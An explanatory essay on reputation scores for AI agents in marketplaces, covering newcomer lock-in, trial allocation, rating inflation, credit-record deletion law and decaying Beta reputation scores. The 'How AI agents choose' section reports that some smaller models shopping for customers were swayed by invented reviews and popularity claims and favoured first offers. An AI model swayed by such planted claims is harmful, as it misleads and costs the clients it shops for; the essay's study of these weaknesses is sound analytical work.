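Suppose an established payment agent in the Osaka directory has a score of 0.90 because it has completed 900 of 1,000 transfers, and it will keep succeeding 90% of the time. A newcomer would succeed 95% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. The directory starts the newcomer at 0.50, as if it had tried ten transfers and completed five.

If 100 clients a day all choose the agent with the highest score, the incumbent gets every job. About ten transfers fail each day, compared with five if the newcomer handled them. The newcomer's score stays at 0.50 because nobody hires it. Even if the incumbent's operator switched to a model that succeeds only 60% of the time, the incumbent would keep all the work, because its score would fall towards 0.60 but never reach 0.50.

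Now suppose the directory sends 5% of transfers to the newcomer. After *n* transfers, the newcomer's expected score is

(5 + 0.95*n*) / (10 + *n*).

The newcomer's expected score reaches 0.80 after 20 transfers and 0.90 after 80. At five transfers a day, the newcomer should catch up with the incumbent in about 16 days, though luck could make it sooner or later. If the directory then sends 95% of transfers to the newcomer and 5% to the incumbent, failures fall to about 5.25 a day.

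A higher starting score wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the directory gave each newcomer one transfer and then displayed a plain average. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing that transfer, and it would then have a score of zero and get no more clients. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would probably pass and start with a perfect score, but it would lose the lead after a few clients had used it. An undeserved low score would therefore last longer than an undeserved high one, because the low-rated agent would get no work that could raise its score.

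Lock-in at the top and exclusion at the bottom need different remedies. New ratings barely change an incumbent's score because its record is long, so giving less weight to old ratings can help. An excluded agent gets no new ratings, so it needs somebody to hire it.

### Early luck and later opinion

Three experiments with people support parts of this account. None of them involved AI agents.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people at random among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. They measured a song's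 quality by its popularity in the first group.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the group that saw no counts. The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of placing them at random. A directory that sorts agents by score works like the list in the second experiment.

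Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Ratings of payment agents may follow quality more closely than downloads do, because whether a payment arrived is less a matter of taste than whether a song is good. But the participants could listen to a song before downloading it, while a client can't try out a payment before sending it.

A displayed score can also influence the next rating directly. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* on a news site where users vote on one another's comments. MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, a random upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended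 to correct a random downvote.

That correction is encouraging, but it required people to keep reading the comments. If clients stop hiring an agent after one unfair complaint, nobody can correct the complaint.

### What a first job is worth

The third experiment, reported in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2013), tested whether one job could get newcomers into the market. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, an online marketplace for remote work. Of the 3,767 applicants who asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and publicly rated their performance. She also gave some of those who did well detailed comments on their work.

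Among applicants who had never worked on oDesk, 30% of those Pallais hired and gave an ordinary short review found another job there in the next two months, compared with 12% of those she didn't hire. Not counting what she paid them, the reviewed workers earned about $27 on average, compared with about $10 for those she didn't hire. An ordinary review made no significant difference to workers who already had experience on the site.

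The public rating seems to have made the difference. Workers Pallais hired were no more likely than the others to get another job while other employers could see only that they had been hired. They became more likely to once their ratings were visible. But among workers with high ratings, a comment revealing a missed deadline reduced earnings by about $35 over two months.

Pallais spent an average of $16.64 per worker, and about 18% of those she hired neither returned the file nor logged any hours. An employer who takes this risk pays for information that mostly benefits the worker and later employers. Employers may therefore try fewer newcomers than would be best for the market as a whole. Pallais estimated that the benefits of her experiment exceeded its costs under plausible assumptions, although the data entry itself produced nothing usable.

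Clients of AI agents face the same problem. If you try a new payment agent and your hotel booking fails, you bear the loss, while everyone else learns to avoid the agent.

### Why one bad rating can be decisive

A newcomer that does get work may enter a market where almost every score is close to perfect. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) reports that the share of workers receiving five stars in a large online labour market rose from 33% to 85% in six years, and that average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

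Better work could explain such a rise, so the researchers compared the stars with the written comments. They trained a model on early reviews to predict a star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted ratings rose much less than the real ones, which suggested that more than half of the increase was inflation. Employers who called a piece of work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

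Employers were more candid in private. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not rehire a worker, 28.4% publicly gave that worker at least four stars. When the marketplace began publishing averages of the private scores, those scores started rising too, even though workers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain that rise, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers also wanted to avoid harming workers' prospects.

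As average scores rise, a three-star rating does more damage, so fewer employers are willing to give one. This raises the average further and makes scores less useful for distinguishing good work from excellent work.

Rating inflation hurts agents with short records most. In a market where the average is 4.85 stars, a new agent with 20 five-star ratings and a single one-star rating averages 4.81, which is below the market average. An incumbent with 1,000 five-star ratings would still average 4.996 after a one-star rating. In early 2007, the average in the market that Filippas and colleagues studied was 3.74, so the new agent's 4.81 would have looked excellent.

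Ratings of AI agents may inflate less if software records whether each transfer arrived. But people still have to judge vaguer qualities, such as helpfulness, and they may rate generously to avoid hurting a small operator's business.

### How AI agents choose

If AI agents do the hiring, lock-in depends on what influences their choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shoppers choosing among eight products. After controlling for each product's position in the list, all three favoured products with lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews. A platform endorsement made a product much more likely to be chosen, while a "sponsored" tag made it less likely.

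The preference for more reviews is reasonable because a high average based on many reviews is more reliable. But it also gives incumbents an advantage that newcomers can't match by doing better work. A platform badge for established sellers could add to that advantage.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI agents shopping for customers dealt with agents representing restaurants and building contractors. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, showed a different bias, based on list position. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, it chose the third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each business about equally often.

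The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Depending on the model and the type of business, shoppers accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where the third offer won 13.3% of the time. Most models also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found, however long the list was.

This bias could help a newcomer that replies quickly, regardless of the quality of its work. It could equally protect an incumbent with faster servers.

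The market had no rating system and no history of repeated dealings, so the experiment can't show whether a good rating would have outweighed a fast reply. Some businesses included invented reviews and popularity claims in their descriptions. These had little effect on the stronger models, but GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid such businesses more often. The two studies suggest that ratings, review counts and timing can all influence AI shoppers, but they don't establish which matters most. They tested how models from 2025 chose products and businesses, not how rated agents compete over the long term.

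### Are incumbents simply better?

An incumbent may get most of the work because it performs better. Agents that often fail tend to lose clients and leave, so those with long records may well be better than the average newcomer. A client who knows only that newcomers succeed half the time has good reason to choose the incumbent rated 0.90, even if a particular newcomer would do better.

Ratings may also correct early mistakes quickly. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model of biased ratings to eBay data in *Learning from Online Ratings*. After 25 transactions, the model had a more than 95% chance of correctly identifying a seller's type. If the same were true of AI agents, a newcomer wouldn't need years to establish itself.

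But an excluded agent may not get the 25 transactions it needs. Smaller differences also take longer to detect. Telling an agent that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take about 290 transactions. Lock-in is therefore most likely to protect a decent incumbent from a slightly better newcomer. The loss on each job is small, but it recurs many times in a busy marketplace.

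### Giving newcomers a trial

Reserving trials for newcomers directly addresses their exclusion, but it risks harming the clients who take part. Suppose the incumbent succeeds 90% of the time, one newcomer in ten succeeds 95% of the time, and the other nine succeed 60% of the time. Giving each of those nine 80 transfers would cause about 216 more failures than sending the same transfers to the incumbent. Once the directory had found the good newcomer and sent it 95 transfers a day, it would prevent about 4.75 failures a day and make up the loss in about 45 days.

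The directory could reduce the extra failures from 216 to about 60 by dropping every newcomer that fails at least five of its first 20 transfers. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time would have only about a 0.3% chance of being wrongly dropped.

These totals count other clients' gains against one client's losses, but a client whose rent goes missing isn't compensated by better service for strangers a month later. A marketplace could limit trials to small, reversible payments, ask clients for consent and cover their losses. It has more reason to pay for trials than any single client does, because it benefits when all its clients learn which agents are good. It should also limit the number of trials per operator, since a bad operator could otherwise easily get more trials by registering new names.

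Confidence intervals can help decide which agents to try. Suppose a newcomer has completed nine of its first ten transfers. Its average is 90%, the same as the incumbent's, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%, while the incumbent's runs from 88% to 92%. Ranking agents by the bottom of the interval favours the incumbent, and ranking them by the top favours the newcomer.

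The lower limit is the safer guide for a large payment. The upper limit is useful for assigning small trials, because it directs them to agents that might be excellent and stops giving them to an agent once its record is bad enough. A newcomer with six successes in ten has an upper limit of about 88%, which is below the incumbent's 92%. However, an agent with no record has an upper limit of 100%, so this rule also needs a cap on new identities.

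Newcomers could instead attract their first clients with low prices. *Harvesting Ratings* models a market where buyers rate value for money and later buyers can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a discount. Low-quality newcomers can then earn good ratings by charging less, which makes all ratings less informative and discourages better newcomers from entering. Showing the price paid beside each rating might reduce this problem.

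### Showing less of an incumbent's history

A marketplace could also limit the advantage of a long record. *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry* (Vellodi, 2026) examines how to do this. In its model, each firm has a fixed quality that nobody knows at first, can serve a limited number of customers and charges a fixed price. Customers who use ratings go only to firms above a certain rating. Newcomers therefore earn nothing from these customers until their ratings are high enough, and their ratings rise slowly because few people review them.

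Vellodi models rating rules that ignore some share of a firm's reviews, depending on its current rating. The best of these rules for customers counts every review until the firm reaches a set rating, then stops collecting them. The firm keeps its rating and its customers for as long as it stays in business, which Vellodi calls "tenure". Tenure makes reaching the set rating more valuable, so more firms are willing to enter and customers have more well-rated firms to choose from. Some low-quality firms keep selling, but in the model the larger supply more than makes up for this.

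The case for tenure is weaker for AI agents. An operator can often serve more clients by running more copies of an agent, so good agents' limited capacity may not be the main problem. Even in Vellodi's model, full transparency is best when prices adjust to demand. A frozen score would also stay the same if an operator switched to a worse AI model, however many transfers the new one failed.

A milder option is to display any count above, say, 200 ratings as "200+" while continuing to update the agent's score. If 90% of an agent's 200 transfers succeeded, its true success rate can be estimated at about 85% to 94%, and 1,000 transfers at the same rate would narrow that range only to 88% to 92%. For small payments, the difference would matter little to a client, and an AI shopper that favours large review counts would have less reason to pass over a good agent with a shorter record.

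## What has been learned from permanent ratings of people?

Deleting an old record about someone can give that person a second chance, but it may leave other people worse off. Credit bureaus have kept files on borrowers for decades, and several governments limit how long those files can count against a borrower. Economists have therefore been able to measure what happens when a record is removed.

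### The arguments for forgetting

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* explains why using a true record in the wrong setting can be wrong. Each setting has norms about what information people may gather and whom they may share it with. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argues that breaking those norms violates privacy, so she objects even to surveillance of people in public. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms and family history to another doctor to help with a diagnosis, but may not reveal the patient's name.

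*The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory is a stronger argument against using one score in every context than against keeping a score permanently. A bank that checks your repayment history after twenty years may be following the norms of lending, but a dating site that checks it the next day is probably violating them. The theory also depends on settled norms, and marketplaces for AI agents have had only a few years to develop them, compared with centuries for medicine.

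In *Useful Void*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger argues that societies forgot by default for millennia and that digital storage has reversed this. Schneier's *Teaching Computers How to Forget* quotes him as saying that people who fear others will hold their words against them years later may "speak less freely and openly". Mayer-Schönberger therefore wants a law that makes software forget most data unless someone decides otherwise.

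MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?* describes a program that asks for an expiry date whenever you save a file and deletes the file on that date. You can change the date at any time. IAPP's *Should we remember to forget* (2010) adds that the prompt is meant to make people think, at least briefly, about how long they need the information.

Letting whoever saves a piece of information choose its expiry date works less well for ratings. A person saving a holiday photo is often the one it could embarrass, but an angry client saving a complaint about someone else could choose the latest date available. The marketplace would therefore have to set the date for ratings.

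In *Reputation bankruptcy*, Jonathan Zittrain (2010) proposes letting people choose to wipe their records while keeping their names, much as some states seal a child's criminal record. He prefers this to a suggestion by Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google, that young people might one day be entitled to change their names on reaching adulthood to escape what their friends had posted about them, which would make whitewashing a legal right.

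Two consequences would discourage people from abusing *reputation bankruptcy*. Those who declared it might have to give up their good record along with the bad, and the gap in their history would remain visible. Under the same rules, an agent with 930 successes and 70 failures would lose all 1,000 results, and clients would see that its operator had requested the erasure.

Zittrain meant reputation bankruptcy for sites that require real identities. Where operators can easily escape a bad record by taking a new identifier, few would declare bankruptcy, because a new identifier leaves no visible gap.

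### Time limits in credit law

The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to information contained in consumer reports* bars credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies more than ten years old, with some exceptions. They must drop most other negative items, such as missed payments, after seven years.

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that these limits bind the bureaus but not the lenders. A bank that lost money on you twelve years ago can apparently still refuse you because of its own files. Musto notes that this could encourage card issuers to merge, since a larger company would have more records of its own. A time limit on public ratings of AI agents could have a similar effect, because the biggest marketplaces would still have their private logs while smaller ones would have only the public record.

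European data protection law produced a much shorter limit in one area. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, kept records of people whose remaining debts a court had cancelled after insolvency. According to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), the public insolvency register kept this information for six months, while an industry code of conduct let credit agencies keep it for three years. Two people asked the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse to order SCHUFA to delete their records. When he refused, they went to court.

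The case led to the CJEU's judgment of 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22). As DataGuidance summarises it, the Court reasoned that a discharge from debt is meant to let a person re-enter economic life, so after six months that person's interests outweigh the public's interest in the information. Keeping the information longer is unlawful, and the agency must delete it as soon as possible. The ruling concerns discharges from debt and doesn't set a six-month limit for every negative entry in a credit file.

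In a related case, C-634/21, the CJEU ruled that producing a SCHUFA score counts as an automated decision, which EU law prohibits in principle, if the score plays a determining role in a bank's decision on a loan. A client who tells software to "accept anyone above 0.9" gives a score the same role, although the rule protects only people.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act prohibits some scores outright. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to either of two results, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces in full:

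- (i) detrimental or unfavourable treatment of people or groups "in social contexts that are unrelated to the contexts" where the data was originally generated or collected;
- (ii) detrimental or unfavourable treatment of people or groups that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

Meeting either condition is enough. An insurer that raised your premium because an AI system had lowered your score for late library books would probably meet the first. A library that banned you for life over one late book, based on such a system's output, might meet the second even though the data never left the library.

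The first condition is close to contextual integrity. Neither condition sets a time limit, but a penalty for a trivial incident from fifteen years ago could be disproportionate. The ban covers private companies as well as governments, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. It applies both to companies that supply such systems and to those that use them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Recital 31*, which gives the reasons for the ban, exempts lawful evaluations of people.

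### What China's system does

China's social credit system is a collection of records, penalties and repair procedures that different authorities run, and much of it concerns companies. There is no single national score for every citizen, although many people picture the system that way.

The *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026), which a city in Liaoning province adopted in June, give a typical definition of social credit as a person's or organisation's compliance with legal duties and contracts. Information about this compliance comes from public records from government bodies and courts, and market records from credit services and trade associations.

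National rules likewise list what authorities may record and which penalties they may impose. GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026) reports that the latest versions contain 13 categories of public credit information and 14 kinds of penalty. China also plans a comprehensive evaluation, which Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) describes as an evaluation of companies, intended partly to help small firms borrow. The law firm CMS reports that the government published a draft national law on social credit in November 2022 and that there has been no further news of it.

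The system also has rules for clearing a record. China's *Administrative Measures for Credit Repair* (2025), in force since 1 April 2026, give people and organisations the right to apply for repair, except where the law or central policy rules it out. Applicants must first correct the misconduct and meet their obligations. Authorities then stop publishing the record, stop sharing it with regulators, local governments and outside credit services, and lift the penalties, according to a copy of the measures from Chongqing's Yuzhong district. When the commission behind these rules issued an earlier trial version, it said China would not impose permanent penalties on offenders, according to China Justice Observer (2023).

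The People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, keeps loan records in a separate database. A late payment normally stays visible there for five years, according to a Securities Times report on the bank's plans. As a one-time exception, the bank agreed to hide individual late payments of up to 10,000 yuan dating from 2020 to 2025 if the borrower repaid in full by 31 March 2026. Borrowers did not have to apply. Larger debts and unpaid ones stayed visible.

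Bankruptcies drop off American credit reports after enough time has passed, whereas credit repair in China generally requires the offender to put things right. An agent marketplace could copy the Chinese approach by giving a complaint less weight once the operator had refunded the client and fixed the fault. This would give operators a reason to compensate victims. But a dishonest operator might then steal from every client and refund only those who complained, so the marketplace would also need to keep count of resolved complaints.

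China's system also shows that information can spread beyond its original setting even without a single score. Authorities can pass individual records to other regulators and attach penalties to those records. Agent marketplaces that publish no overall score could do the same by sharing a blacklist.

### What happens when a record disappears

Musto studied the American ten-year rule with data from Experian, a credit bureau. His main sample contained 44,353 people who had a bankruptcy on their credit reports in July 1994 and 20,000 who didn't. The law had fixed the date of each deletion years in advance, so a jump in someone's score then was unlikely to reflect a new job or a recovery from illness. He compared score changes in the tenth year after bankruptcy with those in other years.

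Former bankrupts with the best recent behaviour gained the most. Those who already scored between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population moved up by about 19 percentile points, such as from the 45th to the 64th. Scores in the bottom tenth barely changed. In the tenth year, credit-card limits for the better-scoring former bankrupts rose by about $1,800 more than the usual trend.

In a smaller sample with monthly data, the gain disappeared within a year. By September 1997, people in the main sample who had lost their bankruptcy flags scored about 8 points lower than their original scores predicted. They owed about $8,200 more than predicted and were more likely to be at least 30 days late on a payment. Musto calls this "market efficiency in reverse", because lenders had lost information that was still useful after ten years.

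That conclusion is stronger for the first year than for later ones. The long-run test compared former bankrupts with people who had no bankruptcy on file, not with former bankrupts who kept their flags. Some of the later trouble may therefore reflect lasting differences between the two groups rather than the extra credit. Musto also mentions that people may handle credit carefully for years because they know the flag will be removed, a benefit his data couldn't measure.

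The size of the jump depends partly on the rule's all-or-nothing design, under which a bankruptcy still counts shortly before the deadline but disappears soon after it. Reducing the bankruptcy's weight gradually would avoid this sudden change.

A later deletion had smaller effects. In 2017 American bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* estimates that people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a public record, credit shifted from groups in which such records were common to groups in which they were rare.

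### Does a bad credit record hurt outside credit?

Employers sometimes check credit reports too, so removing a bankruptcy from them could help people find work. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bad Credit, No Problem?* by comparing two kinds of American bankruptcy. Credit bureaus remove the bankruptcy flag seven years after a Chapter 13 filing, which involves partial repayment, and ten years after a Chapter 7 filing, which cancels most debts at once. Between the seventh and tenth years, only people who filed under Chapter 7 still have a flag.

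The researchers used credit and Social Security data from 2002 to 2011 on several hundred thousand people, according to Yale Alumni Magazine. Removing the bankruptcy flag greatly increased credit limits and borrowing but had little effect on employment and earnings. Dobbie and colleagues explain the difference by showing that a hidden bankruptcy was strongly associated with later credit problems but didn't predict job performance.

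*The Labor Market Impacts of Credit Market Information*, by Bos and Liberman, found a different result in Sweden, where a policy change removed some records of default earlier than others. People whose records were removed earlier were more likely to have a job and less likely to be self-employed, and they earned more. Swedish employers may have relied more on credit records, but the two countries also differ in many other ways.

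If the American result about job performance is right, an employer who rejects applicants over an old bankruptcy treats them badly and gains nothing by it. In that case, contextual integrity and accuracy both count against using the bankruptcy. The two can conflict, though, because information from another setting can be a good predictor and still be unfair to use.

### Who lost in Chile

Deletion can also hurt people who never defaulted. In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting certain defaults. The rule covered 2.8 million people who had defaulted on relatively small amounts, about 67% of all borrowers in default, according to Zimmerman's research summary, *The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information*.

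Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used data on all Chilean bank borrowers and on the deleted records. They trained machine-learning models to predict default with and without the deleted information, which showed how the deletion changed each person's predicted risk. They then compared how much different groups borrowed before and after the deletion.

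Borrowing rose by 11.8% among people whose apparent risk fell and dropped by 6.4% among those whose apparent risk rose. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Apparent risk increased most for poorer people with short borrowing histories and no defaults.

To see why, suppose 100 people have short credit histories. Eighty have always paid, and 5% of them will default on the next loan. Twenty have defaulted before, and 30% of them will default again. If a lender can't tell the groups apart, everyone appears to have a 10% risk. The former defaulters look a third as risky as they are, and the reliable borrowers look twice as risky. Someone with twenty years of repayments on file would hardly be affected, because the lender has other evidence.

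Honest newcomers are in the same position on an agent marketplace. If the marketplace erases early complaints, a new agent with 20 clean transfers looks the same as one that failed 6 of its first 26 and had the failures removed. This confusion does little harm to an incumbent with 3,000 transfers.

Liberman and colleagues also used a model of lending to estimate that deletion made the market worse off overall under various assumptions about how lenders set prices. Zimmerman says in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People’s Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that restricting information often harms the people it is meant to help. In Chile, though, poorer defaulters were among those whose apparent risk fell most. The policy moved credit between two groups of poor people, and whether that was fair depends on more than the total amount of lending.

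### When forgetting can help everyone

There is a theoretical argument that deleting some records can make a market work better. In *Bankruptcy*, Elul and Gottardi (2015) study borrowers who need loans for a series of risky projects. Lenders can't see which borrowers are good risks or how hard each one works. In the 2007 version of the paper, they describe two opposing effects. Before a default, the prospect that it will be forgotten weakens incentives, because failure does borrowers less harm. After a default, forgetting it usually does good.

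In a simplified example, a borrower needs $100 for a project that pays $140 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Hard work costs the borrower the equivalent of $6 and raises the chance of success from 75% to 95%.

Suppose a lender trusts the borrower to work hard and asks for $106 back. A borrower who succeeds then keeps $34. Working hard raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is worth $6.80, enough to justify the effort. A lender who sees an old default and expects little effort has to ask for about $134 to break even. The borrower would then keep only $6 after succeeding, which makes hard work worth $1.20. That is too little, so the borrower stops trying, as the lender expected.

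Deleting the default would put the borrower back among those who pay about $106 and make hard work worthwhile again. The full model also includes the value of future loans, which gives borrowers another reason to protect a restored reputation.

Elul and Gottardi conclude that the best law includes some forgetting of defaults if borrowers care enough about the future and low effort isn't too wasteful. They also find that the government has to enforce the forgetting, because no lender would do it willingly. Each would like its competitors to give defaulters a fresh start while it checks the old records itself. Agent marketplaces might behave the same way.

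The theory doesn't establish how long records should last. The American Economic Association calls this an open question and mentions Swedish research suggesting that a couple of years could be enough. Nor does the theory settle the dispute with Liberman and colleagues, because Chile deleted millions of records at once, including recent ones, whereas Elul and Gottardi ask whether a lasting and predictable rule could be better than none.

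### Who has an interest in a long memory?

Old records benefit other people besides lenders. Reliable borrowers get cheaper loans if lenders can recognise them. Victims of fraud may need the records to prove a pattern or find the person responsible. Future clients would want to know if a payment operator had stolen from customers four years ago, even if it had behaved well since.

Letting records expire also limits deterrence. Suppose a proven theft costs an operator $1,000 a month in lost business and the record expires after a year. The operator loses at most $12,000, which alone wouldn't deter someone who could steal $20,000. A marketplace therefore has good reason to keep records of serious thefts longer than records of late transfers.

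### Which reasons apply to AI agents?

Accuracy matters as much for agents as for people, but the time limits in credit law don't suit agents. Musto found that bankruptcies were still informative after ten years, but the borrower was still the same person. An agent's old failures could become irrelevant within weeks if its operator replaces the model.

The same incentive problem applies to AI agents through their operators. If one bad month lowers what an agent can charge so much that careful work is unprofitable, its operator has the same reason to stop trying as the borrower who owes $134. A fresh start could restore the incentive. But an operator, unlike a borrower, can often register a new agent instead, so letting old ratings expire matters most when the record follows the operator from one agent to the next.

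The arguments from dignity and free expression are about people, who need room to make mistakes, change their views and grow up. Mayer-Schönberger worries that a permanent record makes them afraid to do so. These arguments don't give an AI agent a claim to a clean record for its own sake.

But an operator may be a person. For example, a freelance developer might run one payment agent under her legal name. A bug makes the agent lose 30 transfers, and she refunds every client. Five years later she sells translation software, but the complaints still appear whenever someone looks her up, so the agent's score has become a rating of her.

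European rules might then protect her. If an AI system used her agents' records to score her and a landlord refused her a flat because of that score, the first condition of the social scoring ban might apply, though a court would have to decide whether an agent's conduct counts as her social behaviour. Data protection law could also give her a right to have old entries deleted, but ERC-8004 would make that difficult because even a revoked rating stays readable on the blockchain. The social scoring ban would not help a large company in her position, because it covers only natural persons, although China's repair rules apply to companies too.

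Sealing old complaints would be better for her than displaying them permanently, and better for victims than deleting them. After a fixed period, a marketplace could remove her 30 lost transfers from public view and from her score, but keep them in an archive that courts, investigators and the affected clients could consult. It would have to keep the complaints off public blockchains from the start, because nobody can seal a record that anyone may already have copied.

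## How can a score be made to fade with time?

A marketplace can make a score fade by reducing the weight of old results whenever a new one arrives. It doesn't have to remove results on a fixed date, which is how credit reports handle old bankruptcies.

### The Beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe a widely used method. It keeps two numbers for each agent: *r*, the total weight of its successes, and *s*, the total weight of its failures. The score is

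(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The extra 1 and 2 work like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A new agent therefore starts at 0.5, and an agent with seven successes and one failure has a score of 8/10, or 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far. The score is the average of that curve. (Jøsang and Ismail convert it to a scale from −1 to 1 for display.)

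To make the score fade, the system multiplies both totals by a *forgetting factor* λ, a number between 0 and 1, before it adds each new result:

new *r* = λ × old *r* + 1 if the job succeeded, or + 0 if it failed

new *s* = λ × old *s* + 0 if the job succeeded, or + 1 if it failed

A result from *n* jobs ago has a weight of λ to the power *n*. If λ is 0.95, a result from ten jobs ago has a weight of 0.60 and one from fifty jobs ago has a weight of 0.08. The score is permanent if λ is 1, and only the latest job counts if λ is 0.

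Suppose a payment agent completes 1,000 transfers without a failure, and then an update makes it fail half the time. Fifty transfers later, its permanent record has 1,025 successes and 25 failures, so its score is 1,026/1,052, or 0.975. The score would stay above 0.9 for about 250 transfers after the update.

With a factor of 0.95, *r* levels off at 20 before the update, because each job removes 5% of 20 and adds 1. Fifty transfers after the update, the old successes have a combined weight of 1.5, while the new successes have a combined weight of about 9.2, as do the new failures. The score is then about 0.535, having dropped below 0.9 after about three transfers.

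Improvements also show up sooner. The agent that got a better model needed about 9,800 transfers to raise its permanent score from 0.41 to 0.9. A factor of 0.95 would cut that to about 78.

### What forgetting costs

A score that responds quickly can hold only a limited amount of evidence. The total weight *r* + *s* cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 20 jobs for a factor of 0.95. An agent with no failures therefore scores at most 21/22, or about 0.955, whether it has done 200 transfers or 200,000. A client who needs a success rate of 0.999 for a large payment can't tell from this score whether the agent is reliable enough.

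The table applies five factors to the agent that breaks after 1,000 successes.

| Forgetting factor | Most evidence the score can hold | Highest possible score | Score 50 jobs after the bad update | Jobs before the score drops below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 jobs | 0.917 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 jobs | 0.955 | 0.53 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 100 jobs | 0.990 | 0.80 | 21 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 jobs | 0.999 | 0.96 | 145 |
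| 1 (permanent) | No limit | Approaches 1 | 0.975 | 249 |

A score that fades quickly also fluctuates when the agent's performance hasn't changed. With a factor of 0.95, an agent that steadily succeeds 95% of the time would score below 0.9 about a third of the time by chance alone. In about one comparison in five, it would also rank below an agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

A marketplace could calculate a slow score and a fast score from the same results. A client could require 0.99 on the slow score, to check that failures are rare, and 0.8 on the fast one, to check that nothing has broken recently. With a factor of 0.999 for the slow score and 0.95 for the fast one, the fast score would fall below 0.8 about nine transfers after the bad update, and it would seldom cause a false alarm about an agent that reliable.

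### How often does the agent change?

The right factor depends on how long an agent's behaviour stays the same. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) studies this by modelling an agent that switches between hidden states. In the paper's example, the agent succeeds 100%, 70%, 30% or 0% of the time, depending on which of four states it is in. After each job, it has a fixed probability of staying in its current state and otherwise moves to one of the others. The paper calculates how far, on average, the Beta score is from the true chance that the next job succeeds.

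If the agent stayed in the same state less than half the time, the best forgetting factor was as close to 1 as possible, which means almost no fading. When an agent changes that often, its recent results are a poor guide to its next job, so its long-run average is the best guess. If the agent never switched, forgetting only discarded useful evidence. Fading helped when the agent did change its behaviour, but rarely. For very stable agents, the error depended heavily on the exact factor.

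AI agents probably fall in the range where fading helps, since an operator may run the same model for hundreds or thousands of jobs before replacing it. But a marketplace would still have to choose a value for the factor. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that sets it at 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of jobs over which behaviour stays constant, but they point out that the rule gives no way to estimate *m*.

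The rule can also be slow. If an operator changes models every 500 jobs, the rule gives a factor of 0.998. After a change, the old model's results would take about 346 jobs to lose half their weight, and the next change would come 154 jobs later. When an operator announces a change, the marketplace does better to discount the old record at once, so fading is more useful for changes that nobody reports.

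### Jobs, days or idleness?

In Jøsang and Ismail's score, past results lose weight only when the agent does another job, so an idle agent keeps its score indefinitely. Results also fade faster for busier agents. If each job multiplies the weight of earlier results by 0.95, a result loses half its weight after about 14 jobs. That takes 20 minutes for an agent that does 1,000 jobs a day, and almost three months for one that does five a month.

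Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, use calendar time instead. They built Cairn, a service where AI agents can look up and rate data sources, tools and other agents. Cairn uses a version of the Beta score in which evidence loses half its weight every three days. It then pulls the score towards 0.5 if there is little evidence:

published score = *c* × Beta score + (1 − *c*) × 0.5, where *c* = *n* / (*n* + 3).

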